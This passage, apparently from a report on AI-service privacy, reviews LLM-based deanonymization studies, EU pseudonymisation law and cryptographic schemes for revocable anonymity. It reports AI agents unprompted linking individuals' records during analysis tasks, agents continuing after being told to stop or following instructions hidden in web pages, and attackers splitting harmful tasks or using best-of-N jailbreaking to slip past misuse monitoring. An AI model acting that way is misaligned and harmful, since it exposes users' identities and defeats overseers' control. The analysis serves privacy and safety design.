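The SWE-Chat result comes from only about 30 known users, so 50–75% means roughly 15 to 23 people. Developers are probably easy to recognize because they return to the same project for weeks. WildChat, with 500 to 1,500 known users in each test, is closer to everyday chatbot use. It had no named accounts, so the researchers defined a user by a scrambled IP address and two browser details. This would have split some people into several "users" and may have lowered the success rate.

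A 10% error rate among users who have no named record with the provider is high for an investigation. Suppose a relay has 1,000 users, 200 of whom also have named records. At the WildChat rates, the provider could correctly identify up to 20 of those 200, but could also attach somebody else's name to as many as 80 of the other 800. A match might be worth following up, but a provider that acted on matches without other evidence would mostly accuse the wrong people.

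The researchers also used software to group anonymous conversations by author without naming anyone. On a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards groups for containing all of one author's conversations and nobody else's, it scored about 0.4 to 0.6, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for crude methods such as random grouping. Conversations sent through a relay can therefore be partly linked by user from their text alone. This is bad for users' privacy, but it might help a provider piece together an attack split across unlabelled requests, if the provider could tolerate many mistakes.

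### Finding the person behind a pseudonym

A provider with no named records for a user could still try to identify them by comparing what they wrote with public information. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested how well language models do this with posts on public forums. For 987 LinkedIn profiles, their system searched for the same people among about 89,000 users of Hacker News, a technology forum. At 99% precision, it found the right account for 45.1% of the profiles, which is about 445 correct matches and four or five wrong ones. An older statistical technique, adapted from an attack on anonymised Netflix ratings, found 0.1%.

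The researchers could check the answers because all of these people had linked to their LinkedIn profiles from their Hacker News pages. The researchers removed the links, names and other direct identifiers before the test. However, people who publish their identity have little reason to be careful about what they write, and a whistleblower would probably be harder to find. Lermen and colleagues accept that recall may be lower for the average user, but argue that wrong guesses should be no more common.

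The test was also generous in another way, since everyone the system looked for was in the pool. In a real search, many people would not be. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for the effect:

Precision = π*T* / (π*T* + π*M* + (1 − π)*F*)

Here π is the proportion of people searched for who are in the pool. For those people, *T* is the rate of correct matches and *M* the rate of wrong ones. *F* is how often the system names somebody when the person searched for is not in the pool. For example, if *T* is 45% and *M* and *F* are both 0.5%, precision is 99% when everyone searched for is in the pool, but only 47% when one in 100 is.

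A searcher can limit false matches by declaring a match only when very confident. In an experiment with Reddit users, Lermen and colleagues estimated that even if only one person in 10,000 had a true match, a system could find at least 9% of those people while keeping 90% of the matches it declared correct.

The cost of identifying users matters at least as much as the accuracy. In a smaller test, an AI agent with web access correctly identified 226 of 338 Hacker News users, at 90% precision, for between $1 and $4 a profile. A human investigator might need hours for each one, and pseudonymous users have long relied on nobody thinking them worth that effort.

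Chatbot logs may be harder to trace than years of forum posts. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, took 30 personally revealing conversations from 1,916 ChatGPT sessions and masked names, email addresses and file paths. An AI agent with web access identified one person. For most of the other conversations, it could only narrow the possibilities to a broad group. The researchers could confirm the match because that person's logs came from a group of at most 12 possible users. The result shows that identification is possible, but the sample is too small to give a good estimate of how common it would be.

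Unlike a search engine, a chatbot can ask questions that lead users to reveal more about themselves. Ko and colleagues point out that a search for "knee pain" reveals little, but a chatbot may ask how the injury happened, and the user may then mention the place, the date and the sport.

### Unmasking without the opening key

Suppose a provider stores Marta's conversations under the pseudonym 7f3a and seals her identity. Three of five independent trustees must agree that her conduct meets a defined condition, called a trigger, before they unseal it. An employee who can read the conversations may be able to work out from them that the user is Marta, without the trustees' agreement or knowledge.

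A formal trigger therefore restrains only people who have no other way to read the text. To make it binding, a provider also has to limit who can read, search and copy conversations, and in particular who can compare anonymous conversations with named ones. The provider is best placed to make that comparison because it may hold both. The same concern applies to a business customer that stores the logs or a thief who steals them.

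Software could also unmask someone by accident. Ko and colleagues built pairs of small invented datasets in which exactly one person appeared in both, then gave AI agents ordinary analytical tasks, such as finding out whether customers who write reviews spend more. Nobody asked the agents to identify anyone, but Claude 4.5 linked the person's two records in 70–80% of cases, and GPT-5 did so in up to 25%. Instructions to protect privacy reduced Claude's average linking rate from 77% to 7%, while its score for completing the task fell only from 0.97 to 0.92.

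Each dataset had only ten records, which makes linking much easier than in a provider's logs, and both models are now more than a year old. The result still matters for content-blind review, because if an alert included a remark that the user was probably the vet in a particular town, staff would know who Marta was before anyone had considered whether a trigger for unmasking her had been met.

### Shorter retention and redaction

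Providers could reduce the risk by deleting text sooner or removing identifying details. Having less text probably helps. When Lermen and colleagues tried to match Reddit users across film forums, at 90% precision they matched 3.1% of those who had mentioned one film in both places, but 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

Old text can help identify its writer long after it was written. Pham and colleagues found that matching became less successful as the named records got older, but it still worked far better than chance when the software had only the oldest quarter of the conversations to compare. More records did not reliably improve the results, partly because they also added more candidates. In another of Lermen and colleagues' tests, the system had to match two sets of Reddit comments by the same person, separated by a one-year gap. It correctly matched about a third of users,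 and 99% of the matches it made were correct.

None of these experiments directly compared retention periods, such as seven days and 30 days, so the benefit of a particular limit is unknown. Deletion should help most against people who seek the conversations later, such as a hacker or the other side in a lawsuit. It does little to stop an employee who can read conversations while the provider still has them. It also shortens the period over which software can look for misuse.

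The evidence for redaction is weaker. Pham and colleagues tried one tool that rewrites prompts in a uniform style and another that replaces names with placeholders and removes distinctive habits such as emoji. Neither changed the number of users the software identified by much. The researchers' own defence, which adds text designed to mislead the matching software, made it harder to group conversations by author. But it barely reduced the number of users identified, and a provider that knew what to look for could probably get around it.

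Redaction offers limited protection because a single revealing conversation can identify a user. Suppose a user has 20 conversations, each with an independent 5% chance of identifying them. The chance that at least one does is about 64%. If redaction halves the risk for each conversation, the overall chance falls only to about 40%.

A provider is also limited in what it can remove. If it deleted Marta's name and the name of her town, the text would still describe a vet who was in a custody dispute and about to resign. Removing those facts too would leave little for the chatbot to answer or the misuse classifier to assess.

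### Pseudonymised data in EU law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, but not anonymous data. Data is pseudonymised if nobody can attribute it to a particular person without additional information, which the organisation must keep separately and protect. To decide whether someone is identifiable, an organisation has to consider the means that it or somebody else is reasonably likely to use to identify them, taking into account the cost and the technology available.

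In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered whether pseudonymised data is still personal data when it reaches an organisation that lacks the additional information. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which deals with failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular and passed some of the comments, in pseudonymised form, to the consultancy Deloitte. Several people complained that the SRB had not told them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees EU institutions, upheld their complaint, but a lower court annulled his decision.

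The CJEU overturned the lower court's judgment and sent the case back. According to its press release, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept* (2025), a personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who holds it. The court also held that pseudonymised data is not personal data in every case and for everyone, because pseudonymisation may prevent an outsider from identifying the people concerned. But the SRB's duty to inform people depended on whether the SRB itself could identify them when it collected the comments, so it had to tell them about Deloitte even if Deloitte could not identify them.

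The case arose under a separate regulation for EU institutions, but that regulation defines personal data and pseudonymisation exactly as the GDPR does. For that reason, the law firm Baker Botts expects the ruling to guide private companies too, in *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation*.

The operator of a tutoring app that sends pupils' questions to OpenAI under hashed identifiers would be in a similar position to the SRB. It knows who the pupils are, so it holds the questions as personal data and would have to tell pupils where they go. The questions are personal data for OpenAI only if OpenAI has means of identifying the pupils that it, or someone else, is reasonably likely to use. An AI provider could once have argued that tracing people from their prompts took too much work, but that argument is weaker if an AI agent can sometimes do it for a few dollars.

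The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national regulators, is developing guidelines on anonymisation along the same lines and took comments on a draft until 30 October 2026. Under the draft, the same data can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another, as Chatzitheodorou explains in *It's all 'relative'* (2026).

The law may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. In *Digital Omnibus*, the EDPB and the EDPS urged lawmakers to reject that change because it went well beyond the court's rulings. On 21 October 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents member states, agreed a negotiating position that kept the existing definition and added wording on pseudonymisation, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance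 on Digital Omnibus*. The European Parliament had not yet agreed its position, so negotiations between the two could not begin and the GDPR's existing rules remained in force.

Tar (2026) reports in *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise* that an early September draft of the GDPR revision would not treat pseudonymised data as personal data for an organisation that could not identify the individual. The digital rights group EDRi had already objected to an earlier version, arguing in *Data Omnibus Analysis Council Compromise text* (2026) that organisations can often still identify people in pseudonymised data by combining it with other records. An AI provider that holds years of named conversations would find it difficult to show that it could not identify its users this way.

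## Anonymity that an authority can lift

A provider with years of named conversations can sometimes work out who wrote an unnamed one. If it never attached names to conversations and asked only for proof that the writer is a registered user, it would have no way to find a writer who was planning a bombing. Group signatures are the main cryptographic method for hiding the name while keeping a way to recover it.

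Chaum and van Heyst (1991), in *Group Signatures*, introduced a way for any member of a group to sign messages on the group's behalf. Anyone can use the group's single public key to check that a member made the signature, but only the opener, who holds a special secret key, can find out which member. Manulis, Fleischhacker and colleagues (2012), in *Group Signatures*, a study for Germany's federal information security office, give the example of employees who sign contracts in their company's name. Outsiders do not learn who signed, but the company can identify who authorised a risky deal. For an AI service, the group would be its registered users and the messages would be their prompts.

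### From joining to opening

Suppose Marta, the vet who asked about ketamine, uses an AI service that works this way. The provider registers users and checks their signatures, so it is both the issuer of credentials and the verifier. An outside body is the opener. *Foundations of Group Signatures* (Bellare, Micciancio and Warinschi, 2003) describes a construction that is too slow for practical use but fairly easy to follow. This example adapts it so that users can join at any time and make their own keys.

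When Marta joins, her device creates an ordinary pair of signing keys. She proves her identity to the provider, which signs a certificate stating that the public key is hers. The provider learns that she is a member but never sees her private key, which stays on her device. The opener takes no part in this process and learns nothing from it.

When Marta sends her question, *m*, her device first signs it with her private key to produce an ordinary signature, *s*. That signature would identify her, so the device encrypts it, together with her name, public key and certificate, using the opener's public key and some fresh randomness, *r*. Finally it makes a zero-knowledge proof, π, that the encrypted package contains a genuine certificate and a genuine signature on *m*:

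*s* = Sign(Marta's private key, *m*)

*C* = Encrypt(opener's public key; name, public key, certificate, *s*; *r*)

group signature = (*C*, π)

The provider then verifies the signature by checking the proof π, which confirms that some member signed this exact text and has not sealed a false name. The provider cannot tell from the signature which member signed, or whether the same person asked about child custody on Wednesday. It still receives her wording and, unless she hides it, her IP address.

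If the prompt later meets the trigger for unmasking, the provider sends *m* and the group signature to the opener, which checks π, decrypts *C* and finds Marta's name. The opener needs *m* for the check, so it also learns what she asked, unless her device signed a hash of the text instead. The provider learns her name only if the opener passes it on. The opener's key can open every signature that any member has ever made, so Marta's name stays hidden on her other prompts only because the opener has chosen not to open their signatures.

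The opener also has to prove that it named the right person, which it can do by releasing the decrypted contents of *C* and the randomness *r*. Anyone can then encrypt those contents with *r* and confirm that the result is *C*. The contents include *s*, which only Marta's private key could have produced, so a court can check the opener's answer without trusting the opener. Everyone who sees this proof learns that Marta sent the prompt. Basic group signature schemes omit this proof, and Manulis and colleagues point out that the authority could then accuse anyone it liked.

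### Anonymity and traceability

By the early 2000s, cryptographers had proposed a long list of overlapping requirements for group signatures, most of them stated only informally. Bellare and colleagues replaced the list with two precise definitions and showed that the two together imply all the earlier requirements.

Anonymity means, informally, that nobody without the opening key can tell who signed. In the precise version, an attacker receives the secret keys of every member, then picks two members and a message. One of the two, chosen at random, signs the message. The attacker may ask to have any other signature opened, and must then say who signed this one. The attacker's advantage is

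Pr[attacker says "second" | second member signed] − Pr[attacker says "second" | first member signed]

A scheme is fully anonymous if this advantage is negligible for every attacker with realistic computing power. "Negligible" means that as the keys get longer, the advantage shrinks faster than one divided by any fixed power of their length. The attacker in this test even has the signer's key. So if someone copied the key from Marta's laptop, it would not help them pick out her earlier prompts from the provider's records.

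Traceability means that every valid signature can be opened to reveal somebody who helped make it. The attacker receives the opening key and the secret keys of any set of members it chooses, and may ask the remaining members to sign messages. In a traceable scheme, the attacker still has only a negligible chance of producing a valid signature that either cannot be opened or opens to someone outside the set who never signed that message. So ten users who pooled their keys could not create an eleventh, untraceable identity.

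This definition protects against framing only if the group's manager is honest. In the 2003 model, a single manager generates everybody's secret keys, so a dishonest one could sign as Marta. The definition assumes the attacker may have the opening key, which covers someone stealing that key but not a dishonest manager.

### Why the issuer and the opener are separate adversaries

Bellare, Shi and Zhang (2004), in a sequel also titled *Foundations of Group Signatures*, extended the definitions to groups that people can join over time. In their model, users make their own keys, and the issuer and the opener hold different secrets. Protection against framing becomes a property in its own right. An attacker who controls both the issuer and the opener tries to produce a message *m*, a signature σ, the name of an honest member and a proof τ that she signed. The scheme protects that member if

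Pr[σ is valid for *m*, and a judge accepts τ, although she never signed *m*] is negligible.

The three properties depend on different people being honest. Sakai, Schuldt and colleagues, in *On the Security of Dynamic Group Signatures*, restate the definitions in full, and they come to this:

| Property | Issuer | Opener | What an attacker must be unable to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | May be corrupt | Must be honest | Tell which of two honest members signed |
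| Traceability | Must be honest | May have lost its key to the attacker | Make a valid signature that does not open to a real signer |
| Protection against framing | May be corrupt | May be corrupt | Prove that an honest member signed something she did not |

A corrupt opener can read names, so no scheme can keep users anonymous from it. Traceability in any scheme also requires an honest issuer, because a corrupt one can enrol people who do not exist.

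Framing is different because either the issuer or the opener can do it. The issuer could invent a key, certify it as Marta's and use it to ask about nerve agents. An honest opener would then decrypt the signature, find Marta's name and report it. A corrupt opener could frame her without a false certificate by opening somebody else's signature and announcing that it was Marta's. A definition that treated the issuer and opener as one trusted manager would rule out both attacks by assumption, and a definition that allowed only one of them to be corrupt wouldn't cover collusion between them.

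Marta's defence against both is her private key, which neither has. It works only if someone other than the issuer tells the judge which public key is hers. Manulis and colleagues describe a separate public key infrastructure for this, an independently run register of who owns which key. If the AI provider ran that register too, it could list its invented key under Marta's name and the proof would look valid.

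#### Gaps in the definitions

Cryptographers have since found attacks that these definitions do not prevent. Sakai and colleagues noticed that a scheme could protect Marta from false blame but still let someone else claim her signature. In an efficient scheme by Jens Groth, a dishonest member could forge proof that they had signed an honest member's message. A losing bidder in an anonymous auction could use such a proof to claim the winning bid. For misuse investigations, the worrying case is what Sakai and colleagues call proxy confession, in which the real author pays or threatens another member to take the blame. They proposed a further requirement, opening soundness, and a fairly simple change to Groth's scheme that meets it.

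A signature's date can also be false. In some schemes, the authority publishes a new list of expelled members at the start of each period, and every signature belongs to a period. Bootle, Cerulli and colleagues (2016), in *Foundations of Fully Dynamic Group Signatures*, found that several of these schemes let a recent member date a signature to a period before they joined. A dangerous prompt written in June could thus appear to come from the much smaller group of people who were members in January. An honest opener could still clear those people, but a corrupt or uninterested one might not bother. An honest AI provider's record of when the prompt arrived would expose the false date.

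*Foundations of Dynamic Group Signatures* (Krenn, Samelin and Slamanig, 2025) describes a more recent problem with separating the issuer from the opener. It constructs a scheme that satisfies definitions in the style of the 2004 model, but in which a corrupt opener can make valid signatures without anyone having joined the group, even when the issuer is honest. In an AI service with this flaw, the body trusted to unmask attackers could send prompts that nobody could trace to a registered user. The paper adds three requirements that tie signatures, membership and opening together, and gives a construction that meets them. Krenn and colleagues were still revising it in October 2026, more than 20 years after the original model, which is a reason to be wary of assuming that a scheme with a security proof has no holes.

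### What a monitor loses

A group signature hides whether two prompts came from the same user, as well as who that user was. Bellare and colleagues concluded that anonymity and unlinkability are technically the same property. Unlinkability protects Marta's privacy but makes misuse harder to monitor. A provider that received only group signatures would have to judge each conversation separately, except where it could infer links from the text. It would rarely have strong enough grounds to ask the authority to open a signature, unless a single conversation provided them.

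If the provider required a pseudonym on each request, it could link Marta's requests again. She would still have more privacy than with an ordinary account, because the provider could not look up her name without the opener.

Unlinkability also makes it hard to find an attacker's other prompts after one has been opened. With a plain group signature, the opener would have to open every stored signature to find those of one person, and so unmask everyone else. Traceable signatures, which Aggelos Kiayias, Yiannis Tsiounis and Moti Yung proposed in 2004, avoid this. The authority can release a separate secret for one member, which lets investigators identify that member's signatures without opening anyone else's. They could then reconstruct a known attacker's activity, but they would first need to find a prompt suspicious enough to open.

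### Ways to narrow the power to open

*Identity Escrow* (Kilian and Petrank, 1997) describes how a service can admit someone without asking who they are. The user gives the service information from which an authorised third party could work out her identity, along with a guarantee that this information is genuine. The third party does nothing unless somebody needs the name. This is roughly a group signature turned into a log-in procedure. It suits a building or a website where admission is what matters. It would be less suitable for an AI service, because the user gives the guarantee at log-in but does not sign the prompts that follow, so a dishonest provider could add a forged prompt to her session.

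In both of these designs, every action can be opened. Jan Camenisch and Anna Lysyanskaya published a credential system in 2001 that makes this capability optional. A user can show a credential anonymously and include a sealed identity only when the service requires one. An AI provider using such a system might accept ordinary questions with no way to unmask the user, but require a sealed identity for advanced cybersecurity work. Users would know beforehand which kind of request they were making. An attacker would know too, and might try to get everything he needed without including his identity, for example by splitting the task into harmless-looking questions.

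Threshold opening addresses the risk that a single opener is corrupt, careless or hacked. Suppose three of five holders have to cooperate. If each holder independently had a 5% chance of being compromised over the life of the system, an attacker would have about a 0.1% chance of controlling three or more, compared with 5% for a single opener. The holders may not be independent, though. If all five ran the same software, one bug could expose them all. Some schemes also split the issuer's key in the same way, which makes it harder to enrol invented members.

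#### Opening limited to particular messages

Even when the key is split, the holders can open any signature once enough of them agree. Sakai also helped to develop message-dependent opening, published in 2012, which limits opening to signatures on specific messages. It adds another authority, the admitter, that issues a token for a specific message. The opener needs both its own key and the token, so it can open only signatures on that message. In an anonymous auction, for example, the admitter could issue a token for the winning price alone, and the losing bidders would remain anonymous.

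This works best when the messages come from a short list, as prices do. AI prompts are free text, and changing one word makes a new message that needs a new token. The admitter would have to approve each prompt individually, which is a useful check but slow. A token also covers all signatures on the same message, so if 500 users pasted in a popular jailbreak from a forum, a token issued to catch one of them would let the opener unmask all 500, including security researchers and people who were just curious.

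#### Finding out later whether one was traceable

With an ordinary group signature, Marta has to trust that the opener is not secretly opening every signature. Kohlweiss and Miers (2015), in *Accountable Metadata-Hiding Escrow*, designed signatures that let her check afterwards. At the start of each period, say a month, the authority decides which users it suspects and wants to be able to trace. It gives every user a certificate containing an encryption key, which the user's device uses to encrypt her identity in each signature. Only the authority can decrypt these identities, and only for the users it chose.

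Users cannot tell at the time which kind of key they have, because the authority disguises both kinds. There are two published starting keys. The authority knows the secret for one, and nobody knows the secret for the other. Each starting key is a pair of numbers (*A*, *B*), and the authority picks a random number *r* and gives the user

(*Aʳ*, *Bʳ*)

Without *r*, the disguised versions of the two keys look alike. At the end of the month, the authority reveals *r*. Marta raises the untraceable starting key to the power *r* and compares the result with the key in her certificate. If they match, the authority could not have opened anything she signed that month.

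The authority can therefore still abuse its power, but it cannot hide the abuse if it has to reveal *r*. Kohlweiss and Miers acknowledge that someone who took control of the authority would have access until the abuse came to light. They recommend such systems only where the alternative is unaccountable escrow or no encryption.

The design also suits police who already have a suspect better than it suits AI providers, who usually don't have one. The authority chooses a user by name and then traces what she does next. A provider that has found an alarming prompt from an unknown user doesn't know whom to choose, and if the user had an untraceable certificate that month, the prompt stays anonymous. An extension also lets the authority recover a suspect's past actions, but the authority still has to know whom it suspects.

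### Published costs

Signature size depends a good deal on which guarantees a scheme offers. In *Short Group Signatures*, Boneh, Boyen and Shacham (2004) reduced signatures to about the size of an ordinary RSA signature, a long-established form of digital signature. They proved a relaxed form of anonymity, in which the attacker cannot see the results of other openings. Groth's scheme meets the full 2004 definitions but has longer signatures. A signature in a more recent threshold scheme contains only two elements of a mathematical group and three numbers, or roughly 200 bytes with commonly used parameters. The last column shows how much storage an AI service would need to keep the signatures from a billion requests under each scheme.

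| Scheme | Size of one signature | Storage for a billion |
|---|---|---|
| Boneh and colleagues | Under 200 bytes | Under 200 gigabytes |
| Threshold scheme | About 200 bytes | About 200 gigabytes |
| Groth | 1–2 kilobytes | 1–2 terabytes |
| Kohlweiss and Miers | 11–45 kilobytes | 11–45 terabytes |

The shorter signatures would add little data compared with the text of the prompts. Kohlweiss and Miers described their scheme as mostly of theoretical interest, though they used standard components and thought a purpose-built version could be much smaller.

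Most compact schemes rely on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve. Someone with such a computer who had kept old signatures could read the sealed names without the opener. Schemes designed to resist this exist, but their signatures are considerably longer.

### Systems with and without an opener

ABC4Trust, an EU-funded project, kept the opener in a trial at a Swedish school in the early 2010s. Pupils could use some of the school's online services without giving their names, but a designated inspector could identify a pupil in a serious emergency. This is close to what an AI provider would want, but the trial was tiny and the school already knew the pupils personally.

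The best-known system without an opener is direct anonymous attestation, which Ernie Brickell, Jan Camenisch and Liqun Chen published in 2004. Many computers contain a security chip that can sign statements about the machine's software. A company receiving one wants to know that it came from a genuine chip, but if each chip signed with its own recognisable key, companies could track the machine everywhere. Direct anonymous attestation is essentially a group signature for chips in which nobody holds an opening key. The industry body that writes the chips' specification adopted it.

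Nobody can unmask a misbehaving chip, but others can exclude it. For example, if someone extracts and publishes a chip's secret key, verifiers can recognise and reject signatures made with that key. Bootle and colleagues compare this to group signature schemes in which each verifier checks signatures against a list of revoked members.

Chips could do without an opener because a verifier only has to reject a bad chip, not find a culprit. An AI provider that wants to ban someone is in much the same position, but police trying to prevent a shooting need to know where the person is.

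OpenAI's safety identifiers serve part of the purpose of a group signature, but with much weaker guarantees. The business customer is both issuer and opener, and the end user signs nothing. If an app's owner named the wrong pupil, OpenAI would have no cryptographic proof to check, and the pupil would have no key to show that the owner was mistaken.

### The registered holder and the person typing

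Opening a signature reveals whose credential produced it, but someone else may have been using that credential. None of the definitions above covers that case, and the formal protection against framing applies only to members whose secret keys have not leaked. If a thief copies Marta's key and asks how to culture anthrax, the signature is valid, the opener correctly names Marta, and the proof convinces the judge. She would be worse off than with a password account, because everyone knows that log-ins get stolen, but here the court would have what looks like mathematical proof against her. Sakai and colleagues warn that in schemes without opening soundness, the thief could even "prove" that Marta had written other people's earlier messages.

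Attackers have good reason to prefer stolen credentials, so theft victims may be heavily over-represented among the people an opener names. Suppose a service has a million credentials and thieves hold 1,000 of them. If one rightful holder in 10,000 attempts an attack, and one thief in five does, there will be about 100 attackers using their own credentials and 200 using stolen ones. Two-thirds of the openings would then name a theft victim, even if the opener made no mistakes. These figures are invented, but the proportion could be high even when theft is rare.

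Unlinkability also makes theft harder to notice. The provider cannot see that the holder's behaviour has changed. Marta cannot check a list of recent log-ins, as she could with many ordinary accounts, so she might not learn of the theft until the police call her.

Storing the private key in a security chip that prevents software from copying it would make the key harder to steal. But malicious software on Marta's laptop could still use the chip to sign a prompt, and so could anyone who picked up the laptop while it was unlocked. Requiring a fingerprint for each signature would stop some of this, though it would be very annoying for someone who sends 60 prompts a day.

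Some holders will hand over their credentials willingly. A student might sell his for $50 without asking what the buyer wants it for. Opening a signature made with that credential would lead investigators to the student, who might still be able to describe the buyer or show them a payment. If a credential was obtained with forged documents, opening would lead them to a false name. Traceability guarantees only that a signature opens to a registered member, so the issuer has to check that the registration is true.

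Shared accounts raise the same problem even when the holder has done nothing wrong. If a company registered a single credential for all its staff, opening one of its signatures would reveal only the company's name, which the provider already has. To identify the employee, the company would need a separate credential for each person or its own record of who was signed in. Two people sharing a family computer may have no such record.

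AI agents further weaken the link between the holder and the act. An agent working for Marta would sign its requests with her key, possibly hundreds of them while she slept. If it carried on after she told it to stop, or followed instructions someone had hidden in a web page, opening any of those signatures would still identify Marta.

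## Anonymity that lifts by rule, and penalties that leave it in place

Every scheme with an opener trusts that person or body to unmask only the users it should. Cryptographers have tried to avoid relying on an opener in two ways. In some schemes, a user's identity becomes recoverable when she breaks a fixed rule, and nobody can recover it before then, even with good reason. In others, a user who misbehaves can lose access or money but is never identified. For an AI provider, only a scheme of the first kind could lead the police to someone planning an attack, since the second kind could at most keep that person off the service.

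*Revocable Privacy 2011* (Lueks, Everts and Hoepman, 2012), a report for the Dutch research organisation TNO, sets a strict standard for anonymity that lifts by rule. The system's architecture must guarantee that personal data are revealed only when someone breaks a predefined rule. Storing everything and searching it later for violations does not qualify, because only internal procedures then protect the people who did nothing wrong. Ordinary misuse monitoring at AI companies works this way, so it does not meet the standard.

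### Spending the same token twice

The idea began with digital money. An electronic coin is a string of numbers, so anyone can copy it and spend it again. A shop could call the bank before accepting each coin, but that was expensive in the 1980s. *Untraceable Electronic Cash* (Chaum, Fiat and Naor, 1990), presented in 1988, introduced a scheme that let shops accept coins without calling the bank and exposed anyone who spent a copy.

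When Alice withdraws a coin, her device splits her account number into two parts, and does so many times. If the account number is 1011 in binary and the device picks the random string 0110 as one part, the other part is 0110 ⊕ 1011 = 1101, where ⊕ gives a 1 wherever two digits differ. Either part alone looks random. The coin contains, say, 20 such pairs in locked form, and the shop chooses at random which part of each pair Alice must unlock.

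A single shop never sees both parts of a pair, so it learns nothing about Alice. If she spends a copy elsewhere, the second shop makes its own random choices, and the chance that all 20 match the first shop's is about one in a million. Wherever the choices differ, the bank gets both parts of the pair and can combine them to recover her number (0110 ⊕ 1101 = 1011). To stop Alice from sealing a false number, the bank makes her prepare 40 pairs, inspects 20 of its own choosing, and signs the rest without seeing them.

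In the basic version, the bank could frame Alice, because it knows her account number and could invent both parts. Chaum and colleagues accepted that such evidence would have no legal significance. In their improved version, Alice signs 40 more locked values when she withdraws the coin. The bank sees 20 of them during its inspection and has to unlock at least 21 to prove that she cheated. It can do that only if she has spent the coin twice or it can break the cryptography.

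Camenisch, Hohenberger and colleagues (2006), in *How to Win the Clone Wars*, turned this into a limit on anonymous use. Their examples were licences for online games and cars that report road conditions, but an AI provider could use the same method to allow, say, 200 anonymous prompts a day. Each user would have a dispenser that produces 200 tokens a day, one for each prompt. A token's serial number depends on a secret seed, the date and the token's position in the day's supply, so the 201st prompt would have to repeat one.

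With each token, the provider sends a random number *R*, and the user's device returns

*E* = *PK* × *F*ᴿ

Here *PK* is the user's public key and *F* is a secret value tied to the serial number. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the device followed the formula. A single value of *E* hides the key because the provider doesn't know *F*. If the user repeats a token, the provider gets a second value, *E′*, made with the same *F* but a different number, *R′*. Dividing *E* by *E′* gives *F* to the power *R* − *R′*, and the provider can use this to work out *F* and then *PK*.

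An optional extension then lets investigators find all the user's past and future tokens. That would be harsh on someone who reused a token only because their laptop crashed and lost its record of used tokens. Camenisch and colleagues therefore also designed a version that tolerates a set number of repeats. The provider can detect each repeat but can't identify the user until the repeats exceed that limit.

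If a thief copied a dispenser and both the thief and the owner used the same token, the reuse would reveal the copying, which is an improvement on a stolen group signature key. But it would also expose the owner's identity.

Usage limits would also slow best-of-N jailbreaking. At the 1% success rate assumed earlier, a cap of 50 prompts a day would limit the attacker's chance of success to about 39% on any one day. The cap would help but not be decisive, and someone who needs only six careful questions would never reach it.

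### Counting suspicious events

The closest early precedent for monitoring AI misuse is a proposal from 2000 about the logs that organisations keep to detect intruders on their computers. In *On Pseudonymization of Audit Data for Intrusion Detection*, Biskup and Flegel replaced users' names in these logs with pseudonyms and allowed a name to be recovered only once a threshold was met. They did not want to depend on outside procedures or on mechanisms that an adversary might control.

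Their approach uses secret sharing. Each suspicious event adds one share of a key to the log, and once the log holds enough shares, they can be combined to reveal the user's identity. If the threshold is five, the name stays hidden until the user's fifth failed attempt to open the payroll files. Nobody has to approve the unmasking, but someone has to decide beforehand which events count. The software that writes the log also has to be trustworthy, because it sees the real name before it is hidden.

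An AI provider's classifier could add shares in the same way whenever it flagged a prompt. But judging a prompt suspicious takes interpretation, unlike recording a failed log-in. Even in ordinary security logs, Zimmer, Burkert and colleagues (2020), in *PEEPLL*, still found twenty years later that the need to re-identify people during incident response introduced assumptions that conflicted with the privacy the pseudonyms were meant to provide.

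A threshold can also pick out the wrong people. Lueks and colleagues give the example of Dutch police trying to catch thieves who cut open the canvas sides of lorries at motorway rest stops. A privacy-friendly system could reveal only the number plates that turn up at several stops within a short time, but these would include police cars and roadside assistance vans as well as the thieves' vehicles. Around a nuclear power station, a similar rule would mostly pick out employees and suppliers. On an AI service, it would pick out security researchers, because their work involves asking alarming questions.

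#### Reports from other users

People can do the counting instead of software. *Threshold Reporting Protocol for Traceability in Anonymous Social Networks* (Blazy and Mallordy, 2025) proposes a system in which users report abusive posts by anonymous authors. An authority checks each report, and an author's identity becomes recoverable once the number of validated reports reaches a threshold. Blazy and Mallordy prove that their protections hold even against malicious users or authorities. They also give a version based on lattice mathematics, which should withstand quantum computers.

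Validation matters because fake reporters are easy to create. In *Abuse Resistant Traceability with Minimal Trust for Encrypted Messaging Systems*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) point out that a malicious platform could create any number of fake recipients and have them all report an innocent message. They consider this weakness inherent in threshold reporting. An honest authority would reject the false reports, but the system would then depend on that authority's judgement again.

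The bigger difficulty for AI services is that a chatbot conversation, unlike a post, usually has no other readers who could report it, and a user who has just received help with a nerve agent won't. The reports would have to come from the provider's classifier. Five reports from one classifier are much weaker evidence than reports from five strangers, because whatever caused one false report would probably cause others.

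### A list of forbidden items

A rule can also lift anonymity based on what someone sends. *End-to-End Secure Messaging with Traceability Only for Illegal Content* (Bartusek, Garg and colleagues, 2023) describes a kind of group signature for encrypted messaging that can be opened to identify the sender only if the message is on a list fixed in advance. The main example is known child sexual abuse images. If a recipient reports one of these images, the service can find out who first sent it, however many times others have forwarded it. The sender of anything else stays anonymous, even if the service and the recipient work together.

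The central step is easiest to follow with a list of one item, *x*. The service picks a secret number α and publishes

*A* = *g*^α and *B* = *H*(*x*)^α

where *g* is a public starting value and *H* is a hash. Someone who sends an item *y* picks two random numbers, β and γ, and computes

*Q* = *g*^β × *H*(*y*)^γ and *S* = *A*^β × *B*^γ

Her device locks her identity with the key *S* and sends it with *Q*. If *y* is the forbidden item, *S* equals *Q*^α, so the service, which knows α, can calculate *S* and unlock her identity. If *y* is anything else, *S* looks random even to the service, and her identity stays locked. The sender never learns whether her item was on the list.

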